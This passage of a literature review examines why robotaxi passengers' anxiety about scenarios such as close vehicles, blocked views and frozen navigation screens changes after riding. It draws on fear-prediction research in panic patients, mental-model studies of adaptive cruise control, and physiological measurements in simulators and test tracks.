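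People in separate groups may also use the scale differently. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) asked separate groups to judge the size of a single number by moving a slider. The group that saw −2 rated it higher than the other group rated 2 (2.37 against 1.58 when converted to a scale from 1 to 10), although presumably everyone knew that 2 is larger. The likely reason is that −2 brings negative numbers to mind, and among those it is not especially small. They also showed that a better-known example, in which people rated 9 as larger than 221, came from a confusing response scale and reversed on the slider, but the result for −2 and 2 still supports the general warning.

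In the Seoul ratings, a 5 from someone picturing a nervous beginner may reflect a different amount of anxiety than a 5 from someone who has just had a gentle taxi ride. This casts more doubt on the overall gap of 0.28 than on the rankings. Each rater judged the whole list, so a group that tends to give low scores will do so throughout, and its order will barely change. Comparing ranks does not remove the effect of the imagined friend, however, because changing the driver makes some scenarios more frightening and others less so.

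### Whom passengers believed was driving

The riders' answers also suggest that anxiety depends on who seems to be driving. In the analysis by Lee and colleagues, riders who attributed more of the driving to the machine felt less nervous, uncomfortable and afraid (correlations of −0.32 to −0.38).

These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.38 means that belief in the automation accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in discomfort, and with 28 people the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.66 to −0.01. The three correlations are also largely one finding measured three times, because the same paper's factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, puts nervous, uncomfortable and afraid in one group. None of the three would remain significant after a correction for three tests.

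The passengers rated their feelings about the whole service, and Lee and colleagues did not relate belief in the automation to the 22 scenarios. It is therefore unknown whether the passengers who doubted the automation were the ones who feared a frozen screen.

### Measuring the same people twice

In *Passengers' acceptance and perceptions of risk while riding in an automated vehicle* (2021), Pascale, Rodwell and colleagues took 60 people aged 21 to 82 on a ten-minute ride on open public roads in Queensland, Australia. The car was automated to SAE level 3, meaning it drives itself under certain conditions but a human must take over when prompted. The passengers rated the risk of particular manoeuvres, such as turning, accelerating and braking on the approach to an intersection, both before and after the ride, which avoided the problem of comparing different people.

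Participants rated the risk significantly lower after the ride, and their acceptance of the vehicle rose by a smaller amount. Because the same people gave both sets of ratings, differences between groups cannot explain the drop, but answering the same questions twice might. The ratings measured perceived risk, not anxiety. Still, the result makes it more likely that the lower scores in Seoul partly reflect a real effect of riding, at least for ordinary driving that does passengers no harm.

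The Australian ratings were of manoeuvres the car performed correctly. They give some support to the Seoul finding about close vehicles and blocked views, but none to the finding about the frozen navigation system.

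## Why feared situations become less frightening after a ride

Two processes could explain why people rate traffic dangers lower after a ride, as the Queensland passengers did and the Seoul passengers may have done. People can find a feared situation less frightening than they expected. They can also learn what the vehicle does and stop thinking about problems it never had. Clinical psychologists have studied the first process in people with phobias and panic attacks, and traffic psychologists have studied the second in drivers who use cruise control, but neither group studied robotaxi passengers.

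### Rachman's match-mismatch model

The psychologist Stanley Rachman and his colleagues developed the match-mismatch model in the 1980s, working with people who were afraid of snakes, enclosed spaces or their own panic attacks. In their experiments, people predicted how much fear a situation would cause, went into it for a few minutes, reported the greatest fear they had felt, and then made a new prediction for the next attempt. Later researchers usually count a prediction as a match if it is within 10 points of the reported fear on a scale from 0 to 100. Predictions above that range are overpredictions, and those below it are underpredictions.

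According to the model, fearful people overestimate how afraid they will be more often than they underestimate it. After an overestimate, they predict less fear the next time. After an underestimate they predict more, and after an accurate prediction they predict about the same.

The model also suggests that fears last because people avoid situations they expect to frighten them, so they never discover that they overestimated how afraid they would be. Schmidt, Jacquin and Telch (1994), in *The Overprediction of Fear and Panic in Panic Disorder*, cite research in which anticipated fear predicted what patients avoided better than their past panic attacks did. Something similar could happen with robotaxis, since a person who expects a terrifying ride will probably not book one.

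A wrong prediction about fear mainly affects how much fear people expect next time, not how much they feel. Telch, Ilai and colleagues (1994), in *Match-Mismatch of Fear, Panic and Performance*, tested this on 117 students with a fear of enclosed spaces, who went into a dark corridor twice. The size of a student's error on the first visit helped predict how much fear the student expected on the second. Once the researchers controlled for fear on the first visit, the error did not help predict how much fear the student felt on the second. The Seoul scenario ratings were also predictions, so the model at least deals with the same kind of rating.

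### How much patients overpredict

In 1988, Rachman, Lopatka and Levitt gave 20 patients with panic disorder four tests before treatment. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the patients at first expected more fear than they felt, but this error shrank with each test and was gone by the fourth.

Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same pattern during treatment. Their 25 patients had panic disorder with agoraphobia, a fear of places that would be hard to leave if panic struck, such as buses and crowds. In exposure treatment, patients deliberately enter the situations they fear, and these patients did so 1,977 times in total. Before each trial they rated how much fear they expected, and afterward they rated the most fear they had felt. On a 100-point scale, they expected an average of 12.4 points more fear than they felt. They overestimated the chance of a panic attack even more, putting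 it at 36 percent on average when attacks occurred in only 4 percent of trials.

Patients predicted their fear more accurately as they repeated the same activity within a session. The average error fell from about 15 points on the first trial to about 8 on the sixth, and the share of overpredictions fell from 52 to 30 percent. But the improvement did not carry over to later sessions. Patients overpredicted in 36 percent of trials in their first session and in about 43 percent by the fourth to sixth. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the treatment kept getting harder, because patients moved on to more frightening targets and gave up safety aids such as a companion or a supply of medication. So patients were often predicting their fear of something new.

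The overprediction shrank with repetition in transport and social situations, but not at heights. In the heights exercise, patients looked down from a balcony into a large hotel lobby. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the obvious danger distracted patients from whatever made the place safe.

Van Hout and Emmelkamp (1994), in *Overprediction of fear in panic disorder patients with agoraphobia*, also followed patients through real-life exposure and found that their predictions did not become more accurate during treatment. After overpredicting their fear, patients expected less fear and felt more confident that they could cope. Their reported fear fell within and across sessions whether or not their predictions had been right. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the surprise itself reduces fear. A simpler process, habituation, in which people react less to something the more often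 they meet it, could explain the decline.

The largest of these analyses had similar results. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (Hilleke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,376 exposures by 268 patients in Germany with panic disorder and agoraphobia, who rated the fear they expected and the fear they felt from 0 to 10. Expected fear averaged 6.07 and felt fear 4.70. Over repeated exposures, expected fear fell by 1.38 points and felt fear by 1.26, so the gap between them hardly changed. Patients whose expected fear fell most had the best results at follow-up on every symptom questionnaire, but changes in the size of the gap did not predict how well patients did.

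The table compares first attempts. In all three studies, a prediction counted as a match if it was within a tenth of the scale.

| People and situation | Overpredicted | Matched | Underpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 panic patients, first trial of each session | 52% | 43% | about 5% |
| 241 panic patients, first bus ride | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| 117 students afraid of enclosed spaces, first visit to a corridor | 13% | 59% | 28% |

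Hilleke and colleagues report lower percentages for the bus ride (47.4, 36.2 and 6.3) than those given here because they divided by all 268 patients, including 27 whose records for that ride were incomplete.

The students are the exception, since they underpredicted their fear about twice as often as they overpredicted it. Telch and colleagues had them stand at the far end of a dark corridor 57 centimetres wide, 11.4 metres from a closed door, without telling them how long the test would last. In Rachman's experiments, people stood beside the door of a small cabinet and knew roughly how long they would be there. Telch and colleagues suggest that the students, when predicting their fear, had not considered how far away the exit would feel.

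This fits Taylor and Rachman's explanation of overprediction, described in Wright's (2000) thesis, *An experimental test of stimulus estimation theory, danger and safety*. They argue that people expect too much fear because they overestimate the danger in a situation and underestimate what protects them. Someone at home who reads "a large vehicle ahead blocks the view" may picture the truck but not the low speed or the wide gap behind it. When people don't notice beforehand that protection is missing, they can expect too little fear. A robotaxi passenger can't step out of a moving car, which resembles the corridor, but knows where the ride ends and roughly when. These experiments don't show which of the two situations a first ride is closer to.

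### An updating rule, worked through

A simple formula makes the effect of a mismatch easier to follow. It is an illustration, not something that Rachman or the other researchers fitted to their data:

new prediction = old prediction + a × (felt fear − old prediction)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error a person corrects each time. Suppose a is 0.5 and someone expects an anxiety of 6 when another car cuts in but feels only 4. The new prediction is 6 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 5. If a cut-in on each of the next two rides also feels like a 4, the prediction drops to 4.5 and then 4.25, halving the remaining error each time. After n rides, the prediction equals the felt fear plus (1 − a)ⁿ times the original error (predicted minus felt fear).

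If a situation never occurs, there is no felt fear to put into the formula, so the prediction does not change.

| | Cut-in on every ride, felt as 4 | Situation that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first ride | 6 | 6 |
| After one ride | 5 | 6 |
| After two rides | 4.5 | 6 |
| After three rides | 4.25 | 6 |

After three rides, the passenger ranks the situation they never encountered as much more frightening than another car cutting in, only because cut-ins are common on the road and the other situation is rare.

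The bus rides in the data from Hilleke and colleagues come closest to testing fear prediction in vehicle passengers. Before the first ride, patients expected an average fear of 7.70 out of 10 and then felt 5.80. Before the second, they expected 5.78, almost exactly what they had felt on the first. The prediction fell by 1.92 after an error of 1.90, so a in the formula is about 1. The results were similar for the supermarket, the forest and the two situations chosen individually for each patient. In four of the five situations, the average second prediction was within 0.1 points of the fear felt the first time, and in the fifth it was 0.33 points higher.

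Patients corrected their predictions almost completely but still overpredicted, apparently because the fear they felt kept falling too. Their felt fear on the second bus ride was 4.29, so a prediction of 5.78 was again about 1.5 points too high. If felt fear falls from ride to ride, a person who always expects to feel as much fear as last time will always overpredict. The worked example doesn't show this because it keeps felt fear at 4 throughout.

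These averages come from groups that were not identical. There are 241 complete records for the first bus ride but only 179 for the second, and the people who rode again may have differed from those who did not. When patients took the bus on their own as homework, they expected a fear level of 6.22 on the first such ride, more than they had expected on the second ride during treatment. The 124 patients who recorded that ride were again not quite the same people, but the rise may mean that expected fear increases again when circumstances change. A passenger used to riding with a safety operator in the car might similarly expect more fear before the first ride alone.

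The example also uses the same value of a for pleasant and unpleasant surprises, which may be wrong. Rachman and Bichard argued in 1988 that fear expectations fall slowly, over many harmless encounters, but jump after a single encounter that is worse than expected. Schmidt and colleagues add the evolutionary reason that expecting too much danger harms an animal less than expecting too little. If a were 0.8 after a ride that was worse than expected and 0.5 otherwise, a passenger who expected a fear of 4 and felt 7 would then expect 6.4. After three calm rides, each felt as a 4, the passenger would still expect 4.3.

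The evidence for this asymmetry is mixed. Schmidt and colleagues correlated the size of each error with the next prediction, controlling for the previous prediction. The correlation was 0.41 for underpredicted fear and −0.26 for overpredicted fear, so unpleasant surprises had the stronger effect. For predictions of panic attacks, the two correlations were about equal in size (0.18 and −0.21). The students in the corridor also showed little asymmetry for fear (0.43 and −0.39).

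These correlations don't prove that the surprise caused the new prediction. Some of the pattern could be regression to the mean, since a first prediction that happened to be too high would probably be followed by a lower one anyway. But in one situation after another, the average second prediction in the German data was so close to the fear felt the first time that some real correction seems likely.

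### Learning what the system does

A passenger can also become less afraid by learning how the vehicle behaves, without comparing one level of fear with another. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's working idea of what a system can do and how it fails. The most useful studies of how these models change concern adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to hold a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to intervene.

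Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the same system. Seventeen read a correct account that included the problems they would meet, 17 read an idealised account that omitted these problems, and 17 read an account with additional problems that would never occur. All then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

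After using the system, all three groups had a similar understanding of it, close to that of the drivers who had read the correct description. Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to fade from their mental models. Drivers who had read the alarming description trusted the system less at first than the correctly informed group, but their trust rose steadily. Those who had read the idealised description lost trust as they encountered problems it had not mentioned.

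*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral thesis, adds evidence from the drivers' behaviour to their questionnaire answers. During each drive, participants worked on a visual task that took their eyes off the road. Drivers who expect trouble should put such a task aside, so Beggiato used the number of completed tasks to measure alertness. The correctly informed drivers did less of the task where the system might fail. Drivers who had read nothing about the failures started doing this only after they had experienced one. Drivers who had expected problems that never came were already less alert by the second drive, so people can forget a danger quickly.

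The same research group later studied drivers on real roads. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive one route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement, so going from one drive to two counts for as much as going from five to ten. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, at a total of 185 kilometres or three and a half hours. On real roads too, drivers tended to forget limitations that they had read about but not experienced. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of these limitations periodically, because a driver who has forgotten one will not be ready for it.

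Drivers also learned quickly from use in other studies. In a simulator experiment with more advanced automation, one group read about only a third of the system's limitations and activation conditions. According to *The impact of a priori information on drivers' mental models*, a thirty-minute drive brought their mental models up to the level that fully informed drivers had before driving. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' mental models became more accurate after they experienced a system failure.

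These experiments measured what drivers knew and how much they trusted the system, not how afraid they were. They don't show that a problem stops being frightening once it fades from a driver's mental model, although it would be odd if people kept dreading something they had stopped thinking about.

### From patients and drivers to passengers

If a passenger never meets a danger, its rating stays the same under the updating rule but should fall if the danger fades from the passenger's mental model. The Seoul riders' answers showed both patterns, as the strange warning sound kept its score and the falling object lost about a point. Neither process explains why the frozen navigation screen's score rose.

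The updating rule more plausibly explains reduced fear of situations that occur on an ordinary trip, such as other cars cutting in or pedestrians close to the road. Most of the moments when Seoul passengers clicked were mild, so someone who had expected a 6 would have had reason to lower that rating. But without predictions from before the ride, we can't tell whether they had expected a 6 or a 3.

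Ordinary passengers may not overpredict their fear at all. Hilleke and colleagues write that overprediction appears to be specific to anxious people, and the patients in their study had an anxiety disorder serious enough to need treatment. In *Match or Mismatch?*, Hilleke, Lang and Helbig-Lang (2021) reviewed 50 articles on the model, and most of those that looked for overprediction in anxiety disorders found it. Hilleke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Fear Prediction and Fear Experience in Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025), extends this to fears too mild to count as a disorder, which are closer to those of a nervous first-time rider. Most of the Seoul passengers were probably uneasy at worst, judging by how they rated ordinary taxis.

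Patients and passengers also fear different things. A person with agoraphobia on a bus often fears the panic itself, for example having a heart attack with no way out, and learns on the ride that this does not happen. A robotaxi passenger is more likely to fear that the car will hit something. One calm ride is good evidence against the patient's fear but weak evidence against the passenger's, since serious crashes are so rare that even a fairly dangerous car would get through most trips without one. Passengers may still feel calmer after a single ride.

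Drivers in the cruise-control studies had a duty to intervene, so they had to notice each limitation when it appeared. A robotaxi passenger has nothing to do and may not notice that the car had trouble with a junction unless it brakes hard or stops, so passengers should learn less per kilometre about how the system fails. The drivers also started with a description or a manual, whereas the Seoul passengers got a greeting and a navigation display. If the figure of three and a half hours applied to passengers at all, it would amount to about ten twenty-minute rides, far more than any participant took in Seoul or Delft.

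Researchers could easily test this directly. Just before a first robotaxi ride, they could ask passengers how anxious they expected to be if a car cut in or a truck blocked the view. After the ride, they could use the vehicle's video to find these events, ask passengers how anxious they had felt during each one, and ask for a new prediction for the next ride. The Queensland team's before-and-after ratings came fairly close to this, but they measured perceived risk, not anxiety.

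## Close vehicles and blocked views during the ride itself

In Seoul, riders rated a close vehicle ahead and a blocked view about a point lower than non-riders did. Those ratings don't show how a passenger feels with a bus a few metres in front, and only two riders pressed the clicker because something blocked their view. Other researchers have set the distance to the vehicle ahead, or hidden part of the road, and recorded how people reacted at the time.

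People dislike both situations in ordinary cars too. For *What Makes Passengers Uncomfortable In Vehicles Today?*, Mims, Gangadharaiah and colleagues (2023) interviewed 75 people: 20 graduate students in automotive engineering, 21 adults without technical training and 34 senior citizens. In all three groups, the main sources of discomfort were a distracted driver, following too closely, being near another car that does so, and fog. Most of the older interviewees had presumably been passengers for decades, and they still disliked close following. But the interviews concerned human drivers, and passengers shouldn't be expected to get used to a distracted driver following too closely.

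### Measuring a gap in seconds

Traffic researchers usually express a gap as time headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. A car travelling 12 metres behind a van at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, has a headway of about 0.86 seconds. If the van brakes and the car can brake just as hard, the car must start braking within about 0.86 seconds to avoid a collision. At 100 km/h, the same 12 metres would allow only 0.43 seconds.

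A passenger has the same headway as the driver but doesn't know whether the driver has seen the brake lights ahead until the car slows down. Siebert, Oehl and colleagues (2017), in *The exact determination of subjective risk and comfort thresholds in car following*, describe evidence that people feel no risk above a certain headway and sharply more below it. On the theory they favour, drivers adjust their speed or path as soon as they feel any risk, so they should rarely spend long below this threshold. A passenger can't make that adjustment, so they stay below the threshold for as long as the car does.

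The experiments give little support to the idea that passengers want more room than drivers. Siebert and colleagues had 38 students in a driving simulator say "now" when the gap to the car ahead started or stopped feeling risky (18 students) or comfortable (20 students). The average thresholds were between 1.65 and 1.93 seconds when the simulator controlled the gap and between 1.80 and 2.00 seconds when the students did, which was not a significant difference. Thresholds varied a good deal between students, with standard deviations of more than half a second, but each student's threshold was much the same at every speed.

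Those students still had to steer. In Siebert and Wallis (2019), *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, 35 students sat in a simulated car that drove itself and used a lever to show how comfortable they were with the distance ahead. They saw ten headways from 0.5 to 4 seconds at each of three speeds, in clear weather, in fog and behind a truck. The table shows the shortest headway with a median rating on the comfortable side, and the equivalent distance.

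| Speed | Behind a car, clear weather | Behind a car, fog | Behind a truck, clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s (21 m) | 2.5 s (35 m) | 2.5 s (35 m) |
| 100 km/h | 1.25 s (35 m) | 1.75 s (49 m) | 1.75 s (49 m) |
| 150 km/h | 1.0 s (42 m) | 1.25 s (52 m) | 1.5 s (63 m) |

At 50 km/h in clear weather, participants with no control of the car were comfortable with a headway of 1.5 seconds. The comfort threshold at that speed was 1.71 seconds in the earlier experiment, in which students steered, so participants without control did not need a longer headway. Unlike the students' ratings, theirs depended on speed, and the same headway felt less comfortable at 50 km/h than at 150 km/h. This matters for robotaxis because they do much of their driving in cities. Siebert and Wallis argue that a simple dislike of losing control can't explain the effect of speed, since it should lower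 comfort equally at every speed.

The type of road may explain part of it. The simulator showed a city street at 50 km/h, a rural road at 100 and a three-lane motorway at 150, so speed and surroundings changed together, as they did in the Seoul alley. The participants were students with an average age of 22, and a simulated gap can look more dangerous than a real one. The exact thresholds may therefore be too high for real traffic.

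Human drivers often keep shorter gaps. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), another simulator study, drivers spent 28.3 percent of their car-following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. A robotaxi that kept similar gaps in city traffic would often follow more closely than most of the students in the self-driving simulator found comfortable.

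### When something blocks the view

At 50 km/h, the shortest comfortable headway was 1.5 seconds behind a car and 2.5 seconds behind a truck, a difference of 14 metres. Drivers also seem to want more room behind trucks. In the motorway simulator, they spent only 13.2 percent of their truck-following time at gaps below 1.5 seconds, less than half the figure for cars. Siebert and Wallis acknowledge that the truck's size, and not only the blocked view, could have lowered comfort, and they suggest repeating the test with an ordinary car with opaque windows.

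A test in a real car gave a different result. Scharringa (2025), in *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, analysed a Wizard of Oz test that the engineering company Siemens ran on a closed track at Griesheim, Germany. Thirty-two passengers aged 18 to 82 rode beside a professional driver hidden behind a black panel. They completed four laps, each with the same five scenarios:

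- a pedestrian at a crossing, in plain view
- roadworks
- a pedestrian at a crossing, hidden by a parked van
- another car cutting in
- following that car along a straight road

The car stopped after each scenario so the passengers could rate their comfort and safety from 1 to 5, but they rated the cut-in and the car-following together. Electrodes on two fingers recorded their skin conductance throughout.

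The parked van made no significant difference to the ratings, whether the driver drove calmly or aggressively (p-values from 0.32 to 0.89). It also made no significant difference to the number or size of brief peaks in skin conductance. In both styles, the driver approached the hidden crossing 20 km/h faster than the open one, so the hidden crossing should, if anything, have felt worse.

This contradicts the simulator result less directly than it seems to. A truck ahead hides the traffic whose braking would warn a passenger, and does so for as long as the car follows it. The parked van hid one pedestrian at the roadside for a few seconds. The passengers were also on a test track, where they could reasonably assume nobody would let the car hit a person. Most of their ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to appear. The Seoul item concerned a large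 vehicle ahead, so the truck in the simulator is the closer match, although the simulator participants were only watching a screen.

### How the body reacts to a close vehicle

Dillen (2019), in *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, tested 20 passengers in a real automated car with no hidden driver. The experiment varied the car's driving style across four kinds of event and recorded passengers' skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements. All of these measures rose when there was a vehicle ahead and when that vehicle was closer.

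When there was a vehicle ahead, passengers also reacted more strongly to braking and other acceleration, and to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Their reactions were stronger in events where the car stopped than in those where it kept moving. Skin conductance also helped predict how comfortable or anxious passengers said they were, so the reactions probably included some unease as well as alertness.

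Most of the students in the self-driving simulator had found gaps of one second or less uncomfortable at 50 km/h, but the passengers at Griesheim seemed to react differently. On the calm laps, the driver followed the other car at 30 km/h with a gap of 40 metres, or 4.8 seconds. On the aggressive laps, he followed at 50 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, the 0.86 seconds worked out above. Of the five scenarios, car-following drew the weakest brief skin responses and also the smallest change in them between calm and aggressive driving.

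The difference may come from how gently the car drove. It accelerated or braked at no more than 1 m/s² while following, so there was little motion for the closeness to make worse. In *Biosignal Analysis to Assess Mental Stress in Automatic Driving of Trucks*, ten people in a simulated automated truck followed another vehicle at 4, 8 and 12 metres while sensors recorded the sweat on their palms and the tension in their jaw muscles. Stress rose as the gap shrank, was higher when the gap varied than when it stayed constant, and jumped when the truck suddenly slowed. The closest gap at Griesheim was as large as the widest automated gap in that experiment.

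Scharringa's distance data were also incomplete because the camera detected no object in 185 of the 590 recorded scenarios. Scharringa warns that this may be why distance seemed to have so little effect on skin conductance. The finding that closeness matters, especially when the car brakes, is therefore more reliable than the finding that it doesn't.

Passengers at Griesheim rated the two encounters with the other car as less comfortable and less safe than the two with pedestrians, but only on the aggressive laps. Scharringa suggests that harder driving in the vehicle scenarios could explain the difference, but the published driving settings don't support this. On aggressive laps, the target speeds were 50 and 70 km/h for both pairs of scenarios, and the maximum acceleration or braking was higher at the pedestrian crossings (5 and 6 m/s²) than during the cut-in (4 m/s²) or the car-following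 (1 m/s²).

The other car itself therefore probably lowered the ratings, perhaps because a collision with a car is more likely to injure the passenger than a collision with a pedestrian. But passengers gave one rating for the cut-in and the car-following together, so it is unclear how much of their discomfort came from the small gap. The cut-in produced the strongest skin responses of all five scenarios, which fits the clicks recorded in Seoul.

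In the same test, the youngest passengers, aged 18 to 34, rated the scenarios as least safe and had the strongest skin responses, while men and women did not differ significantly. This casts some doubt on the idea that the Seoul riders gave lower ratings than the online raters because they were younger, though each age group had only six to ten people.

### Whether the reaction fades with repetition

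Passengers rode four laps of the same track, but the driving style changed every lap, which makes it hard to tell whether they got used to a close vehicle. For every passenger, laps one and three were calm and laps two and four were aggressive. A passenger who was less comfortable on lap two than on lap one was therefore also being driven more aggressively. Even the two aggressive laps are hard to compare, because a calm lap came between them.

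Scharringa reports no separate test of the effect of lap. The closest comparison comes from the crossing with the parked van, where the pedestrian stayed put on laps one and four and crossed on laps two and three. Comparing crossing with not crossing within one driving style therefore also compares lap one with lap three, or lap two with lap four. Neither comfort ratings (p = 0.54 and 0.90) nor brief skin responses differed significantly in either pair. On the aggressive laps, the slow-moving part of the skin signal varied more on lap four than on lap two, which one would not expect if passengers were calming down. But the pedestrian's behaviour changed along with the lap, so these comparisons cannot show whether passengers habituated.

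Skin conductance rose from lap to lap in every passenger. Like other researchers, Scharringa treats this as a measurement problem rather than a sign of growing arousal, because warmth, moisture under the electrodes and changes in the gel can all raise the reading over time. Scharringa corrected for the drift by fitting a straight line to each lap's signal and subtracting it. This also removes each lap's average level, so the average can no longer show whether a passenger became calmer between lap one and lap three.

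In *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) had forty people take two automated drives in a simulator. Each drive included three approaches to a slower truck, so each person met almost the same danger six times. The car travelled at 100 km/h and the truck at 80 km/h. Automated braking began 9 metres behind the truck, at a headway of about a third of a second, and the gap shrank to 4.2 metres. Despite these small gaps, skin conductance did not correlate significantly with discomfort, according to Scharringa's review of earlier research.

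The existing experiments therefore don't show whether passengers stop reacting to a close vehicle after several rides. A clearer test would keep the speed and braking identical on every lap. Half of the passengers would ride with the same short gap throughout, and the other half would have a long gap on the early laps. This would separate the effect of time spent wearing the electrodes from the effect of time spent close to another car.

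### Why ratings can fall while the body still reacts

The simplest explanation is that the Seoul riders' ratings, though lower, were still above the midpoint of the scale for both situations. People who expect that much anxiety would probably sweat a little when those situations occur.

Some of the reaction may also have little to do with anxiety. At Griesheim, skin conductance was most closely related to abrupt movements of the car. Its relationship with comfort and safety largely disappeared when Scharringa compared laps driven in the same style. The measurements could be used to distinguish rough rides from smooth ones, but not to identify slightly worrying moments.

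Passengers' ratings and skin conductance disagreed in both directions during encounters with vehicles and pedestrians. On calm laps, passengers had more skin-conductance peaks around the other car than around pedestrians, but rated the two as equally comfortable and safe. On aggressive laps, they rated the other car as worse, but the number and size of the peaks did not differ significantly. One passenger gave every scenario the top rating although their skin conductance varied clearly, and another gave varied ratings but had an almost flat signal. Scharringa excluded the first passenger's ratings and all of the second's data. This is sensible when looking for a relationship between the two measures, but it leaves out kinds of passengers that real robotaxis will carry.

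Drivers' physical responses are also hard to interpret. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota with automated speed control and steering support, which they had to supervise. Skin conductance responded most clearly to risky events, but it stood out from its usual level in fewer than half of them. Drivers also pressed a sensor with their thumb to show how much risk they felt, but half said they sometimes forgot.

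Heart rate may be even less useful for passengers. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stressful driving tasks raised heart rate by about half a standard deviation during manual driving, but by only 0.09 standard deviations during fully autonomous driving. The autonomous figure comes from just 44 people in three studies, and its margin of error is wide enough to include the manual result.

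The rating and the reaction may also concern different gaps. Some automated cars leave far more room than people do. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware.Universe followed another vehicle in 120 test runs. Its headway while cruising never fell below 5.5 seconds, while the paper's upper limit for normal driving was 2.2 seconds. After a ride like that, a passenger might take a "very small" distance to mean 15 metres. If the next car braked hard and stopped 3 metres behind a bus, her palms might sweat as much as anyone's.

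## Why malfunctions can worry riders more

Riders in Seoul rated a frozen navigation system more than a point higher than non-riders did, although Yoo and colleagues report that this failure did not occur in their tests. Neither of the processes that could reduce fear after a ride explains the higher rating. Because their screens never froze, riders had no experience of that fear to learn from, and forgetting about a problem that never happened would have lowered their rating. A robotaxi user quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes the more expected change, saying that after several rides without the problems they had feared, they "gradually feel more at ease".

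Three riders in Seoul did click because of errors in the car's position or route, but they rated those moments more than two points lower than riders rated a frozen system. Three riders is a very small sample, and a navigation system that shows the wrong position is a smaller fault than one that has stopped working. Still, anyone who learned from those moments should have lowered their prediction. If the ride did raise the rating, it was probably by changing what riders thought a frozen screen would mean.

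### The screen as evidence

Yoo and colleagues suggest that riders could predict the car's behaviour only from the navigation display, so they would take a display failure as a failure of the self-driving technology. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumption behind this explanation, that people judge the driving by the display. In the study, 232 people in the United States watched short videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions on the dashboard and aloud. Each participant saw nine traffic scenarios in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. In one version the explanation was correct, for example "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another, the car gave the wrong reason, mentioning a cyclist instead. In the third, it also gave the wrong action, announcing that it was merging right when it was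 only slowing down.

| Rating after the video | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The fall in confidence seems reasonable, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising because the car drove equally well each time. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and a viewer has few other clues to what it has detected. Confidence was also about half a point lower when the announced action would have caused an accident.

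The experiment supports the idea that passengers use the display to judge the driving, but it exaggerates the effect somewhat. Participants saw the same scene three times with different explanations, which made the errors hard to miss. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment tested the effect of wrong information but not of missing information. A frozen map involves both, because it shows a position the car has already left and gives no information about the next turn.

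Two papers study failures more like a failed screen. In the simulator study *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions*, 38 people rode in a car that drove itself under certain conditions. Each experienced two failures: ransomware, which locks a system and demands payment, and the loss of the car's turn signals. Trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware. *Under pressure*, which covers the same two failures, explains that people busy with something else are more likely to miss a silent failure than an obvious one. A ransom demand also means a criminal has got into the car's systems, so losing a display cannot explain all of the larger fall in trust.

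The difference between obvious and silent failures may help explain another result from Seoul. Riders gave a slightly lower score than non-riders did to a left turn made with the right indicator on, although that fault could cause a crash and a frozen map probably would not. Passengers in the first field test could hear the indicator but could not tell which side was flashing, so they would have had trouble noticing the wrong signal, whereas the navigation display was directly in front of them.

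One piece of evidence from Seoul suggests that missing information is not frightening in itself. Four riders clicked because the car had not given them enough information about a stop, a detour or getting out, and their mean rating was only 3.00. The navigation display was presumably still working then. Passengers may tolerate a car that gives them little information as long as they can see that it is still tracking its location.

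### Nobody to take over

The frozen screen might also have worried riders because they noticed that no driver could deal with it. Yoo and colleagues asked participants whether they had any concerns about the service and counted 28 answers, with some people giving more than one. Unreliable technology accounted for 53 percent of the answers, and many of the others were about the lack of control or of anyone to communicate with. One participant wanted a button that would mechanically stop the car. These worries fit the higher rating, but Yoo and colleagues interviewed people both before and after the ride and do not say when each concern came up, so some passengers may have had theirs before they rode.

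The team also asked what participants would do if the car behaved abnormally, for example by suddenly changing its route or showing an error. In 41 percent of the 29 answers, participants wanted a connection to the control centre, reasoning that a problem requires a human rather than a machine. In another 38 percent, they said they would force the car to stop. So in about four answers in five, participants wanted something a taxi driver normally provides, either a person to talk to or someone to stop the car. The other answers included calling another taxi, waiting in the car and doing nothing. One participant would get out if the car stopped, but would jump out if it kept driving abnormally.

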